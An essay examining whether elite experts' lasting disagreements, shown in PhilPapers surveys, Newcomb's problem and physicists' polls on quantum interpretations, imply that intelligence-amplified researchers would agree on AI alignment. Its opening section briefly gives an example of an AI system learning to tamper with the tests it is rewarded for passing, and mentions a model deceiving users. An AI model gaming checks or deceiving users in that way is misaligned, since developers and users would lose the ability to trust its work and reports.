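# Persistent disagreement among elite experts, and whether greater ability would bring agreement

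## The argument from expert disagreement and the terms it uses

Physicists agree on what quantum mechanics predicts but disagree on what kind of world it describes. Any two competent physicists who calculate the energy levels of a hydrogen atom get the same numbers, and experiments match them. The same two may well disagree about whether the wavefunction, the mathematical description of a quantum state, is a real thing or a summary of what an observer knows. *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* (2025), reprinted in Scientific American, reports a large survey by the journal *Nature* whose respondents disagreed on this question. Versions of the dispute go back to the 1920s.

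Philosophers have long argued about free will and the basis of morality, and economists still argue about how far government spending can lift an economy out of a slump. A persistent disagreement is a division on one question that lasts for decades among people who know each other's arguments and evidence. Elite experts are researchers in the top tier of a field by appointment, publication or invitation to an expert panel. They are about as clever and well informed as people get, so if cleverness and information were enough to settle these questions, they ought to be settled by now.

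The puzzle has practical importance for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems, including those more capable than people, reliably pursue what their designers or users intend. For example, a developer who wants working software might train a system by rewarding code that passes a set of tests, and the system might learn to tamper with the tests. A programmer can catch this by reading the code, but similar behavior is much harder to catch when no person can follow what the system is planning.

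Some people who think alignment is too hard for today's researchers propose producing better ones through human intelligence amplification (HIA), which means raising human cognitive ability by biological or other means, including genetic engineering. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want frontier AI development halted first, argue for this in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on amplification, makes a related argument in his blog post *HIA and X-risk part 1*.

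Whether intelligence brings agreement matters to this proposal in two ways. First, somebody has to recognise the right strategy, and others have to act on it. If amplified researchers formed camps, groups of experts who share answers to several linked questions and defend them over years, governments and companies would have to choose between camps with no better means of choosing than they have now. Second, and more directly, Benson-Tilsen counts on agreement as part of the benefit. He expects amplification to produce many people who work out independently that alignment is very hard and that misalignment is lethal, and he thinks AI developers would struggle to keep up their morale against a nearly unanimous warning from people clearly more capable than themselves. A divided group of geniuses would have a much weaker effect, because every developer could cite one who agreed with them.

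### The argument

The case for doubting that amplification would bring agreement runs as follows.

1. Elite experts have high ability.
2. They share the evidence on the central questions of their fields.
3. They stay divided on many of those questions for decades.
4. So high ability and shared evidence do not suffice for convergence.
5. Alignment resembles the questions on which experts stay divided.
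6. So more able alignment researchers need not converge.

In this argument, ability means general capacity for reasoning and problem solving, as distinct from knowledge, temperament and judgement. IQ is one imperfect measure of it. Shared evidence means data and arguments that all parties know, even if they disagree about what these show. Convergence means that most experts move towards the same answer over time, whether or not that answer is true.

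The philosopher David Chalmers defines convergence more exactly in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014). He measures how much agreement grew over a period on the answer that was dominant at its end. He treats convergence to the truth separately, since a field can also converge on a mistake.

A professorship reflects persistence, good teachers and luck as well as ability, so the premise that elite experts have high ability is less secure than it looks. It would help to compare the most able members of a field with the rest. To Chalmers, disagreement on the big questions appears, on the face of it, about as common among the most able philosophers as among philosophers generally. He doesn't measure this, so his impression is only weak evidence. Studies that relate measured ability to people's opinions can test the same point.

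The premise about shared evidence is easier to doubt. Two economists may have read the same papers but learnt different things from years of working with a particular kind of data, and they could not put much of that knowledge into a paper. One has to find out case by case how much this private knowledge contributes to a dispute. The claim that experts stay divided is the easiest to test by counting, and polls of philosophers, physicists and economists provide direct evidence on it.

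The fourth line follows from those three premises. If high ability and shared evidence were enough for agreement, experts who had both would converge, and on some questions they haven't. A single clear case of such disagreement would establish the conclusion. But the conclusion covers only the level of ability that present experts have, and amplification is a proposal to go beyond that level.

The philosophers Colin McGinn and Peter van Inwagen hold that humans are not smart enough to answer the big philosophical questions. If they are right, the argument has a gap, because experts below the required level of intelligence might disagree indefinitely while people above it would see the answer and agree. As Chalmers reports him, van Inwagen reasons that the lack of progress makes it implausible that humans are well above the required level, and that it would be a coincidence if they were exactly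 at it, so the level is probably higher. Chalmers is not convinced by the appeal to coincidence, because humans already seem to be just barely at the level required for a huge range of scientific and mathematical questions, and the same could be true of philosophical ones. He leaves the matter open, and adds that if McGinn and van Inwagen are right, cognitive enhancement might be the way to find the answers.

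So the conclusion about alignment researchers also depends on the assumption that amplification would not carry people over such a threshold. Comparisons between more and less able people can make this assumption more or less plausible, but they cannot establish it, because every subject comes from the existing range of human ability.

Whether alignment resembles the questions that divide experts depends mostly on feedback, meaning information, independent of the experts' own opinions, that shows whether an answer was right. An engineer gets such feedback when a bridge falls down. The best support for the resemblance comes from advocates of amplification. Benson-Tilsen describes building a general AI as a one-shot problem, in which a first failure kills everyone and leaves nobody to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that humans are not yet at the level where thinking they have a solution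 to alignment correlates strongly with having one. All three take these facts as reasons to want cleverer researchers, but the same facts suggest that cleverer researchers who disagreed would have a hard time finding out who was right.

On the other hand, researchers can run experiments on today's AI systems, and much of alignment work looks like ordinary engineering with ordinary test results. The history of how scientific disputes ended and the record of what alignment researchers now disagree about both help to determine how close the resemblance is.

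The conclusion that amplified experts "need not converge" is modest. It means that greater intelligence would not guarantee agreement, but it leaves open how likely agreement would be. Anyone deciding whether to fund amplification would want to know that likelihood, and the six lines do not provide it. Amplification could also succeed without initial agreement. One amplified researcher might find a solution that the others could check even though none of them had believed in the approach, much as mathematicians can verify a proof of a conjecture on which they had held different hunches. People also disagree about whether a solution to alignment could be checked in this way.

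### What experts can disagree about

Two alignment researchers advising a company on whether to release a new model could give opposite advice for several reasons. They may disagree about a fact, such as whether the model would deceive its users when it would gain from doing so. They may agree on every fact and probability but differ in values, because only one would accept a small risk of catastrophe to get medical cures sooner. They may mean different things by a word, if one calls a model "aligned" when it does what its developer wants and the other only when it acts for the good of everyone affected. Or they may disagree about which question matters, with one concerned about this model's behaviour next month and the other about what its successors will do in ten years.

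These disagreements bear differently on the argument. A lasting dispute about facts is the clearest evidence that ability and shared evidence aren't enough to produce agreement, since there is an answer and able people have failed to converge on it. A dispute about values might last forever even among people of unlimited intelligence. If a domain has no objective truth, then, as Chalmers puts it, nothing there acts as a magnet for opinion. He has some sympathy for this view about ethics, but he points out that it doesn't explain why philosophers fail to converge on the further question of whether moral truths exist.

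Disputes about words should be the easiest to resolve, and Chalmers thinks they are common. He sees a significant verbal element in many debates about free will and language. But he finds that a substantive dispute often remains after the parties clarify their terms, and he thinks it quite implausible that the dispute about the relation between mind and body is purely verbal. Disputes over which question matters can appear as disagreement in a poll but can do little harm, since a field may benefit from having some people work on each question.

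Real disputes mix all of these. An alignment strategy combines predictions about how AI systems will behave with a judgement about which risks are worth taking, so amplified researchers could in principle agree on all the predictions and still support different strategies. More intelligence would help most with the predictions.

### Counting disagreement

Reporting opinions as percentages loses information, including how strongly people hold their views. Someone who accepts a view believes it is correct, while someone who leans towards it finds it more likely than its rivals but remains unsure. The PhilPapers survey, a large poll of professional philosophers, collects these answers separately. According to the magazine The Point, respondents to the 2020 edition could accept, lean towards, be neutral about, lean against or reject each option. Published summaries often add acceptance and leaning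 together, as Chalmers does in his list of the 2009 results.

The merged figure does not distinguish weak disagreement from strong disagreement. Two experts who are each 55% confident in opposite answers to a yes-or-no question count as opponents, just as they would if each were 95% confident, though a modest new finding could bring them to agree. Confidence also matters for action. An engineer who only leans towards thinking a safety method works has a good reason to wait, and in practice may side with a colleague who leans the other way.

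For the spread of answers itself, a convenient measure is pairwise disagreement, the chance that two experts drawn at random give different answers. If the shares of the answers are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₖ, the chance that both experts give the first answer is p₁², the chance that both give the second is p₂², and the sum of these squares is the chance that they agree. Pairwise disagreement is what remains:

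D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

In an invented field that splits 40/30/30 over three answers, the squared shares are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09. They add up to 0.34, so D is 0.66, and two experts chosen at random will disagree about two times in three. In a field that splits 80/10/10, the squared shares are 0.64, 0.01 and 0.01, and D is 0.34, so about a third of random pairs disagree even with a four-fifths majority.

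The highest possible value depends on the number of answers. It is 0.5 for two answers and about 0.67 for three, so the 40/30/30 field is nearly as divided as a three-way question allows, and a two-way question could never reach the same figure. To compare questions with different answer options, Chalmers suggests a related index, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement over all pairs to the disagreement expected by chance. It also gives less weight to disagreements between neighbouring answers than to those between distant ones.

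An index is only as good as the poll behind it, and polls can overstate or understate disagreement. A poll can overstate it by asking only contested questions. A question tends to count as big in a field partly because people disagree about it, so a list of today's big questions is almost bound to show disagreement. Philosophers also agree on many things that nobody polls. Frances, in *Extensive philosophical agreement and progress*, gives three kinds of example: claims that certain considerations are reasons for or against a view, elementary truths about fundamental notions, and heavily conditional claims of the form "if this and this hold, then that follows".

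Chalmers's remedy is to take the questions that were big at an earlier date and check how many have since been resolved. Mathematicians have clearly solved around ten of the 23 problems that David Hilbert posed in 1900, and partly solved seven more. None of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) has led to universal agreement, and almost none has come close. The comparison is rough and rests on one list per field, but selecting questions that are still contested cannot explain the difference between the fields.

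A forced choice can also inflate division. An expert who thinks the question is badly posed, or who has no view, must either pick an answer, which adds noise, or tick "other". But two people who tick "other" may not share a view. If the last 30% in the 40/30/30 field all ticked "other" and no two of them held the same view, D would be about 0.75 instead of 0.66.

Survey results also depend on who replies. About 47% of the roughly 2,000 philosophers approached in 2009 completed the PhilPapers survey, while *Nature* e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers and received a little over 1,100 responses, around 7%. A low response rate doesn't bias the results if those who answer resemble those who don't, but people with a cause are more likely to answer. Suppose 90% of a field holds one view and 10% another, and the minority is three times as likely to reply. The minority then makes up 25% of the responses,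 and D appears to be 0.375 when its true value is 0.18. If the majority is more likely to reply, the field looks more united than it is.

Small polls are also subject to large sampling error. MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists’ Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013) describes a poll of 33 participants at a 2011 conference on quantum physics and the nature of reality. Even in a random sample of 33 physicists, a share of 40% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. The people who attend a conference on that subject are not a random sample of physicists.

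Polls understate division when one label covers different views. Some physicists who favoured the same interpretation in the *Nature* survey gave different answers to follow-up questions about it. In the earlier example of a field that splits 80/10/10, if the 80% who chose the same label consist of two equal groups who understand it in incompatible ways, the real split is 40/40/10/10, and D rises from 0.34 to 0.66, the same as for the 40/30/30 field.

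## Philosophers in the PhilPapers surveys

David Bourget and David Chalmers have polled professional philosophers twice. In 2009 they asked members of 99 leading departments 30 questions, and 931 people took part. In 2020 they asked a much wider group 100 questions. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the results of the 2020 survey. The survey's home page, *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, mentions no newer round.

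The 2020 target group had 7,685 members. Most held permanent or tenure-track posts in six English-speaking countries, and the remaining 1,573 worked elsewhere but had published in English. In all, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. The target group is too broad to call elite, but Bourget and Chalmers also identified 100 "comparable departments" for comparison with 2009, chosen mostly by their score in a ranking of doctoral programmes. The 2,407 philosophers in these departments, of whom 648 (27%) responded, are closer to the elite experts the argument is about.

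Every respondent received 40 main questions and ten chosen at random from the other 60, and could volunteer to answer the rest. They could accept an answer, lean towards it, endorse several answers, write in their own, or say that they were undecided or that the question was too unclear. The main results count leaning as support and leave out people who skipped a question or did not know the issue well enough. The questions come mostly from the English-language analytic tradition, a bias that Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge.

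Bourget and Chalmers also compared respondents with the target group, using a database of publications and affiliations and guessing gender from first names. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were about one and a half times as common among respondents as in the target group, and women were under-represented. Reweighting the answers to correct for field and gender moved few results by more than three percentage points. The largest change was in the share who think true contradictions are impossible, which fell from 54% to 45%. Bourget and Chalmers think other biases probably remain, but they had too little information to measure them.

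### Where philosophers agree and where they split

The table lists nine of the main questions, from the most agreed to the most divided. The first column of pairwise disagreement treats "other" as a single answer, and the second includes only people who chose a listed answer. Both scale the shares to add up to 100%. For personal identity and normative ethics, where many respondents endorsed several views, the shares for named views count only respondents who endorsed only one view.

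| Question | Shares in 2020 (%) | Disagreement, all answers | Disagreement, listed answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| External world | non-sceptical realism 80, idealism 7, scepticism 5, other 10 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| A priori knowledge | yes 73, no 18, other 9 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Science | realism 72, anti-realism 15, other 13 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Free will | compatibilism 59, libertarianism 19, no free will 11, other 11 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
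| Mind | physicalism 52, non-physicalism 32, other 16 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Abstract objects | nominalism 42, Platonism 38, other 20 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Newcomb's problem | two boxes 39, one box 31, other 30 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Personal identity | psychological view 39, biological view 16, further-fact view 13, other or several 32 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Normative ethics | virtue ethics 25, consequentialism 21, deontology 20, other or several 34 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

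Philosophers mostly agree that there is a world outside our minds and that we can know about it, that we can know some things without relying on experience, and that successful scientific theories describe real things. I doubt many people outside philosophy would object to the first or last claim, so the agreement may owe little to philosophical argument.

Philosophers disagree about whether numbers and other abstract objects exist. Those who picked a side split about evenly between Platonists, who say they do, and nominalists, who say they don't. Philosophers also disagree about whether a person survives over time through psychological continuity, the continued life of an organism, or some further fact. In ethics, the three standard theories, which prioritize character, consequences and duties respectively, have nearly equal support.

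Some of this disagreement is noise from the order of the questions, but order probably explains little of the disagreement in the table. The survey contained two puzzles about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one, you can divert it onto a track where it kills one person, and in the other, you can stop it by pushing a man off a footbridge. Excluding "other" answers, 89% of philosophers would divert the trolley when the puzzles came in one order, and 78% when the order was reversed. But when Bourget and Chalmers tested every pair of questions in the survey, they found only one other order effect that was hard to attribute to chance, and it did not involve any question in the table.

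Bourget and Chalmers found small clusters of related views among philosophers' answers, but no large ones. Theists, for example, tend to reject physicalism, the view that the mind is wholly physical, and to believe in a free will that is incompatible with determinism. But two philosophers who disagree about God may well agree about abstract objects. When Bourget and Chalmers looked for a few underlying dimensions that might explain the whole pattern of answers, the strongest accounted for only 12% of the variation and the next for 9%.

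### Newcomb's problem

The division over Newcomb's problem is harder to blame on vague terms or missing facts than the division over most of the questions in the table, because the puzzle supplies all the facts. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

You face two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and a closed one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the closed box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor with an excellent record forecast your choice. It put the million in the closed box if it forecast that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it forecast that you would take both. You know all of this, nobody can change the contents now, and all you want is money.

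One-boxers reason from the predictor's record. If the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice people make, the average takings are:

one box: p × $1,000,000

two boxes: (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. One-boxers average more whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, which is barely better than a coin toss.

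Two-boxers start from the fact that the money is already in place. Let q be the probability that the closed box contains the million. Nothing you do now can alter q, so the comparison becomes:

one box: q × $1,000,000

two boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever q is. A friend who could see into the closed box would advise you to take both, whatever was in it.

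Each side accepts the other's arithmetic but rejects its choice of probabilities. Evidential decision theorists use the probability that the closed box contains the million given your choice, because your choice is evidence of what the predictor did. Causal decision theorists count only what your choice brings about. One-boxers point out that people like them leave richer. Two-boxers answer that the predictor rewards people disposed to choose badly, and that anyone who finds a million in the closed box could have left with $1,000 more. Playing the game for real wouldn't settle the disagreement, since both sides expect the same payouts.

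A difference in values can't explain the disagreement either, because the puzzle stipulates that you want only money. Part of the disagreement may come from the two sides using the word "rational" differently, but they would still disagree about which boxes to take after clearing that up.

Of the 1,071 philosophers who gave some answer on Newcomb's problem in 2020, 39% would take both boxes and 31% would take one, so at least three in ten chose wrongly, whichever answer is right. The other 30% were undecided or gave a different kind of answer. A further 714 respondents skipped the question or said they didn't know the problem well enough. This is one of the clearest cases for the argument from expert disagreement, because everyone has all the relevant evidence and able people have still disagreed for more than half a century.

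### Changes between 2009 and 2020

To check whether philosophers are converging despite their disagreements, Bourget and Chalmers compared the 2009 answers with those from comparable departments in 2020. They counted only people who endorsed a single answer and treated skipped questions as "other", so the figures for this comparison differ from those in the table above.

Views changed very little on the questions that divided philosophers most. Support for two-boxing went from 31.4% to 31.2%, and support for one-boxing from 21.3% to 20.1%. Platonism fell from 39% to 37%, and nominalism from 38% to 37%. Views were also stable on the questions where most philosophers agreed, with realism about the external world rising from 82% to 83% and scientific realism falling from 75% to 74%.

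Across the 29 questions for which Bourget and Chalmers list figures, the leading answer of 2009 gained support on 11 and lost it on 18. I would not read this as growing disagreement among philosophers, because the 2020 form made it easier to endorse several answers at once, which lowers the count for each single answer. For example, support for classical logic fell from 52% to 40%, but support for its non-classical rivals rose by less than two points, and most of the loss went to "other".

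Opinion on some questions shifted between the 2009 and 2020 surveys. In 2009 more philosophers thought aesthetic value was objective than subjective, but by 2020 the subjective view was slightly ahead. The leading view on moral motivation also changed, to the view that a person can sincerely judge an act wrong without feeling any motivation to avoid it. Both new leading views have under 40% support, so neither shift brought the field much closer to agreement.

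Bourget and Chalmers also followed the people who answered both surveys. Most swings in this group were under two percentage points, which fits the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds. Much of the difference between the changes in departments and in individuals seems to come from younger staff who weren't there in 2009. However, a slow convergence over a century would be hard to see in eleven years.

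### Do the better informed agree more?

Specialists know the arguments on their own questions better than other philosophers do. If fuller information brought agreement, they ought to be less divided.

Decision theorists agree more about Newcomb's problem than survey respondents as a whole. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a blog post that breaks the answers down by field, reports that 73% of 48 decision theorists would take both boxes and 21% would take only one. Their pairwise disagreement, the chance that two of them give different answers, is 0.42, against 0.66 for all respondents. The sample is small, and the 73% has a margin of error of about 13 points, but the gap is large. The blogger, a convinced one-boxer, calls the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong", so greater agreement among specialists has not ended the dispute outside their field.

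On other questions the pattern is mixed. Leaving out "other" answers, 73% of philosophers in general accept classical logic, the standard system in which every statement is either true or false, but only 54% of specialists in logic do. Among philosophers of science, 77% accept scientific realism, compared with 84% of their colleagues. Bourget and Chalmers list the questions on which specialists and non-specialists differed by more than chance would readily explain. In the 27 such comparisons with two possible answers, specialists were further from an even split than non-specialists in 18 and closer in the other nine. Specialists therefore agreed somewhat more overall, but the list omits every question where the two groups gave similar answers.

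Most specialists in a field can also hold a view that most other philosophers don't share. Among philosophers of religion, 78% are theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Specialists in different fields may also disagree with each other on a question that both can claim to know about. For example, 61% of specialists in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century philosophy accept the principle of sufficient reason, which holds that everything has an explanation, but only 36% of metaphysicians do.

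Philosophers of religion may have chosen the field because they already believed in God, or they may have come to believe by studying the arguments. Bourget and Chalmers say that their data do not settle which explanation is right. The same doubt applies to decision theorists, who may have learnt two-boxing from their teachers or may have seen that it is right. Researchers would have to follow students from before they specialised to tell these explanations apart.

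In ethics, specialisation does little to reduce disagreement. Among 132 normative ethicists in the comparable departments, 46% endorsed deontology, 36% virtue ethics and 32% consequentialism. A quarter endorsed a combination.

The comparable departments also provide a rough test of whether elite philosophers agree more than philosophers in general. On Newcomb's problem, they favour two boxes over one by 43% to 28%, with almost the same pairwise disagreement as in the whole sample. They are somewhat more united on physicalism, which 59% accept, compared with 52% overall. A department's ranking is a poor measure of its members' ability, but the figures fit Chalmers's impression that the most able philosophers are about as divided as the rest. The figures are better evidence than his impression, because *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014) found that philosophers had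 quite inaccurate beliefs about how common different views are in their own profession.

### Why there has been so little convergence

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers argues that philosophers have converged on the truth about their big questions far less than mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists have about theirs. He first argues that philosophers haven't converged much on any answers. He then assumes that when researchers in the other fields converge, they are at least as likely as philosophers to be converging on the truth.

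He bases his claim that philosophers have not converged partly on the 2009 survey, in which the leading answer fell short of 60% on 23 of the 30 questions. He acknowledges that a proper test would need similar surveys from 1909 and 1809, and from other disciplines. According to *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), philosophers still haven't converged on the big questions, even though their output has long been growing.

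Chalmers's first explanation for the disagreement is that philosophers can nearly always deny a premise of an opposing argument. Mathematicians start from axioms that everyone accepts, and experimental scientists start from observations that others can repeat. Philosophical arguments for large conclusions need further premises, and an opponent can reject these without having to accept intolerable consequences.

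In philosophy, a "zombie" is a creature physically identical to a human being but without consciousness. One argument against physicalism is that we can conceive of zombies, that what we can conceive of in this way is possible, and that if zombies are possible, consciousness is something over and above the physical. In the 2020 survey, 16% of philosophers said that zombies are inconceivable and so rejected the first step. Another 37% found them conceivable but not possible, and so rejected the second. Only 24% thought them possible. A majority therefore rejected the argument, but they disagreed about which step is wrong.

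In Chalmers's view, such arguments still eliminate crude versions of a theory and force its defenders to build better ones, so the disagreement becomes more sophisticated. It is therefore doubtful that greater ability alone would do much to bring agreement, since it would help critics find better objections and also help defenders answer them.

Why philosophical premises should be so easy to deny is a further question, and Chalmers weighs several answers besides the absence of objective truth and verbal disputes:

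- Questions may leave philosophy once somebody finds a method for settling them, as happened when physics, psychology and economics became separate disciplines. Chalmers sees something in this, but psychology has not settled how mind and body are related, and the explanation doesn't tell us why the questions left behind are so stubborn.
- Philosophical claims may lie too far from any data. The same is true of scientific theories about the very small or the distant past, on which scientists have often managed to agree.
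- Careers and loyalties may keep disputes alive. Chalmers thinks W. V. Quine's standing in the profession helped to make the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths unpopular for decades. Scientists have careers and loyalties too, however.
- Human minds may be badly suited to philosophy, perhaps because evolution never selected for it. It presumably never selected for abstract mathematics either.

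Chalmers accepts that all of these explanations may be partly right. He thinks a full explanation would have to identify what is distinctive about philosophical questions and why human minds or institutions handle such questions badly, and he considers the problem open.

McGinn's view, as Chalmers reports it, is that humans are not smart enough for the big questions, which is a strong form of the last explanation. In McGinn's own work on the mind-body problem, the limit is more about which concepts humans can form than about how intelligent they are. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it, as a monkey's mind is closed to electrons. Making people more intelligent might overcome the limit Chalmers describes, but if humans cannot form the necessary concepts, they might become much quicker and more accurate reasoners and get no closer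 to an answer.

McGinn's thesis also does not fully explain why philosophers disagree. It would explain why they have not found the answers, but people who cannot find an answer could all remain undecided. In the survey, 40% of respondents called themselves undecided on the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about probability, but more than four in five took a side on the nature of mind. We would still need to explain why people feel able to answer a question that is beyond their reach.

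Stoljar argues in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?* that philosophers have solved some of their most famous problems, and that we overlook this because new problems on the same topics replace the old ones. For example, Descartes's argument that the mind cannot be physical assumed that matter is simply extension in space. Philosophers and scientists later replaced that assumption with the view that matter is something that fills space. Descartes's argument then failed, and in Stoljar's view this solved his version of the mind-body problem.

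His other example is David Hume's argument that it is irrational to infer future cases from past ones. As Stoljar reads it, the argument assumes that a conclusion is reasonable only if the premises logically guarantee it. Almost no philosopher now believes this. A conclusion can be reasonable because the premises make it probable enough, or because they explain it.

Stoljar presents both problems as sets of three claims that cannot all be true. In each set, one claim limits what can be true or what we can reasonably believe, and philosophers solved the problem by rejecting that claim. He answers the objection that this is merely negative progress by arguing that anyone who resolves such a conflict has to reject something. He also rejects the objection that the same problems are still with us, arguing that philosophers now ask different questions about the same topics. Today's debate about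 consciousness, for example, does not depend on the idea that matter is extension. He notes that historians still study the fall of Rome, and nobody concludes from this that they have learnt nothing about it.

I think Stoljar is right that these are advances, and Chalmers could accept most of his case, since he agrees that philosophers converge on smaller and negative claims. But the new questions divide philosophers too. About half of them support physicalism today, and the failure of Descartes's argument against it doesn't show whether it is true. Stoljar's point does weaken the argument from expert disagreement where that argument relies on how long disputes have lasted. The dispute about mind and body that seems to have gone on since the 1640s may be a series of shorter ones, some of which ended. Newcomb's problem is harder to break up in this way, because philosophers are still arguing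 about the puzzle that Nozick published.

Bourget and Chalmers take no position on whether any of this movement leads towards the truth. Surveys could guide us to the right answers if philosophy tended to converge on the truth, but Bourget and Chalmers say it is not clear that it does, and they do not claim that their own surveys provide such guidance. They do consider surveys useful as a record for future historians and as a check on what philosophers say about one another's opinions.

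## Physicists and the meaning of quantum mechanics

Unlike philosophers, physicists can often settle an argument with an experiment, and quantum mechanics is among their best-tested theories. Their disagreement over what the theory implies about the world starts from a very simple laboratory situation.

### The measurement problem

An electron has a property called spin, which a detector can register as "up" or "down". Suppose the detector has a pointer that swings left for up and right for down. Physicists can also prepare an electron in a superposition, a combined state that they write as

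a · up + b · down

The squared sizes of the numbers a and b give the probabilities of the two results. If each probability is ½, the pointer will swing left about half the time.

The Schrödinger equation describes how quantum states change over time. It is linear, which means that if you know what happens to each of two states, you can get the result for their combination by adding. The detector consists of atoms, so the equation ought to cover it as well. Since an up electron sends the pointer left and a down electron sends it right, the superposition should become

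a · (up, pointer left) + b · (down, pointer right)

Nobody has ever seen a pointer in a state like that. An experimenter who looks finds it on the left or on the right. Textbooks therefore add a second rule, on which the state "collapses" to one of its two parts when somebody measures it. Together the two rules describe what physicists observe. But as the blog post *The problem with quantum measurements* (2019) points out, collapse is incompatible with the Schrödinger equation, which leaves both pointer positions in the final state, so the problem is more than that nobody has derived collapse from the equation. The rules also don't specify which interactions between atoms count as measurements.

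### What happens to the electron

According to the Copenhagen interpretation, which grew out of the work of Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, the electron had no definite spin until the measurement produced one. Bohr placed the detector in the ordinary classical world and treated it as separate from the quantum system, but the interpretation leaves vague where that world begins. Bohr and Heisenberg also differed on several points, so the interpretation is less unified than its name suggests. According to *Has Anything Changed?* (Jedlička, Kos and colleagues, 2025), Heisenberg introduced the name only in 1955, when he was defending the view against a rival.

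Supporters of information-based, or epistemic, views think the quantum state describes what somebody knows or expects. When an experimenter sees the pointer on the left, she revises her expectations, much as she would on hearing a lottery result, and nothing physical has to change suddenly. The comparison is imperfect because most supporters deny that the electron carried a hidden result before the measurement. In QBism, an extreme version, a measurement result is personal to the observer.

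Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that there is no collapse. In his view, now known as many worlds, both parts of the final state are real. The experimenter is also made of atoms, so she becomes part of the superposition. One version of her sees the pointer on the left, another sees it on the right, and each thinks her result is the only one.

In pilot-wave theory, which Louis de Broglie suggested in 1927 and David Bohm revived in 1952, the electron is always in one definite place and a wave steers it. The detector splits the wave into two paths, and the electron's exact starting point determines which one it follows. The result looks random because nobody can know the starting point precisely enough.

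Spontaneous-collapse theorists change the Schrödinger equation. In the first detailed model, from 1986, each particle collapses at random about once every few hundred million years, so a lone electron almost never does. A pointer might contain 10²³ particles, which would produce around ten million collapses a second. A collapse of any one particle fixes the position of the whole pointer, so it settles on one side almost at once.

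Spontaneous collapse changes the equation, so its predictions differ slightly from those of standard quantum mechanics. The other four views lead to the same predictions for practically any experiment physicists can now perform.

### How physicists answer

According to Scientific American, 36% of the roughly 1,100 respondents to *Nature*'s July 2025 survey favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, 17% an information-based view, 15% many worlds, 7% pilot-wave theory and 4% spontaneous collapse. Another 4% chose relational quantum mechanics, in which quantum states describe only relationships between systems.

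Among those who picked one of these six answers, pairwise disagreement is 0.73. This is higher than the 0.66 for the three standard theories in ethics, though six answers leave more room for disagreement than three.

Of those who chose Copenhagen, 29% said the wavefunction represents something real and 63% said it is only information about the probabilities of results. Counting these as separate answers raises pairwise disagreement to 0.82. But the 63% sound much like supporters of information-based views, and combining the two groups brings the figure back down to 0.71. Physicists appear heavily divided under any of these groupings.

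Respondents split evenly on whether there is a boundary between the quantum and classical worlds, with 45% answering yes, 45% no and 10% unsure. In the double-slit experiment, electrons pass through a screen with two slits and build up an interference pattern behind it. *Nature* also asked whether an electron that nobody observes goes through both slits, and 31% said that it does, 14% that it doesn't, and 48% that the question is meaningless.

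Most of the physicists don't hold their interpretations very firmly. Only 24% thought their favourite was correct, and the rest considered it adequate or useful in some circumstances. According to Gizmodo's *After 100 Years of Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can't Agree on Anything*, more than half of those who chose Copenhagen were not very confident in their answer. A physicist who finds one interpretation useful isn't contradicting a colleague who finds another useful, so the percentages favouring each interpretation overstate the conflict. The 24% who think theirs is correct are better evidence of real disagreement.

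CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) breaks the *Nature* results down by career stage and finds varied views in every generation. This counts against the idea that younger physicists are converging strongly on one answer, which would bring the field to agreement as older ones retired. However, a single survey can't separate the effects of age from those of when people trained.

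### Why the earlier polls show no trend

Physicists have been polling one another about the meaning of quantum mechanics since the 1990s. Max Tegmark collected votes from 48 people at a workshop in Maryland in 1997. *A Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics* (Schlosshauer, Kofler and Zeilinger, 2013) gives the full results of the 2011 conference poll in Traunkirchen, Austria, that MIT Technology Review covered. For *Surveying the Attitudes of Physicists Concerning Foundational Issues of Quantum Mechanics* (2016), Sivasundaram and Nielsen wrote to 1,234 physicists at eight universities and got 149 replies. Jedlička and colleagues e-mailed researchers at four Czech institutions, and 30 answered the question about interpretations.

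Two newer polls covered a range of controversies in physics. *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025) reports 81 answers on quantum mechanics from a 2024 conference. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) used an open online questionnaire that *Physics Magazine* posted in summer 2025.

| Poll | Respondents | Copenhagen (%) | Many worlds (%) | Pilot wave (%) |
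|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland workshop, 1997 | 48 | 27 | 17 | 8 |
| Traunkirchen conference, 2011 | 33 | 42 | 18 | 0 |
| Eight universities, 2016 | 149 | 39 | 6 | 2 |
| Copenhagen conference, 2024 | 81 | 28 | 11 | 4 |
| Czech institutions, published 2025 | 30 | 60 | 7 | 23 |
| *Nature*, 2025 | about 1,100 | 36 | 15 | 7 |
| *Physics Magazine*, 2025 | 1,675 | 36 | 11 | 6 |

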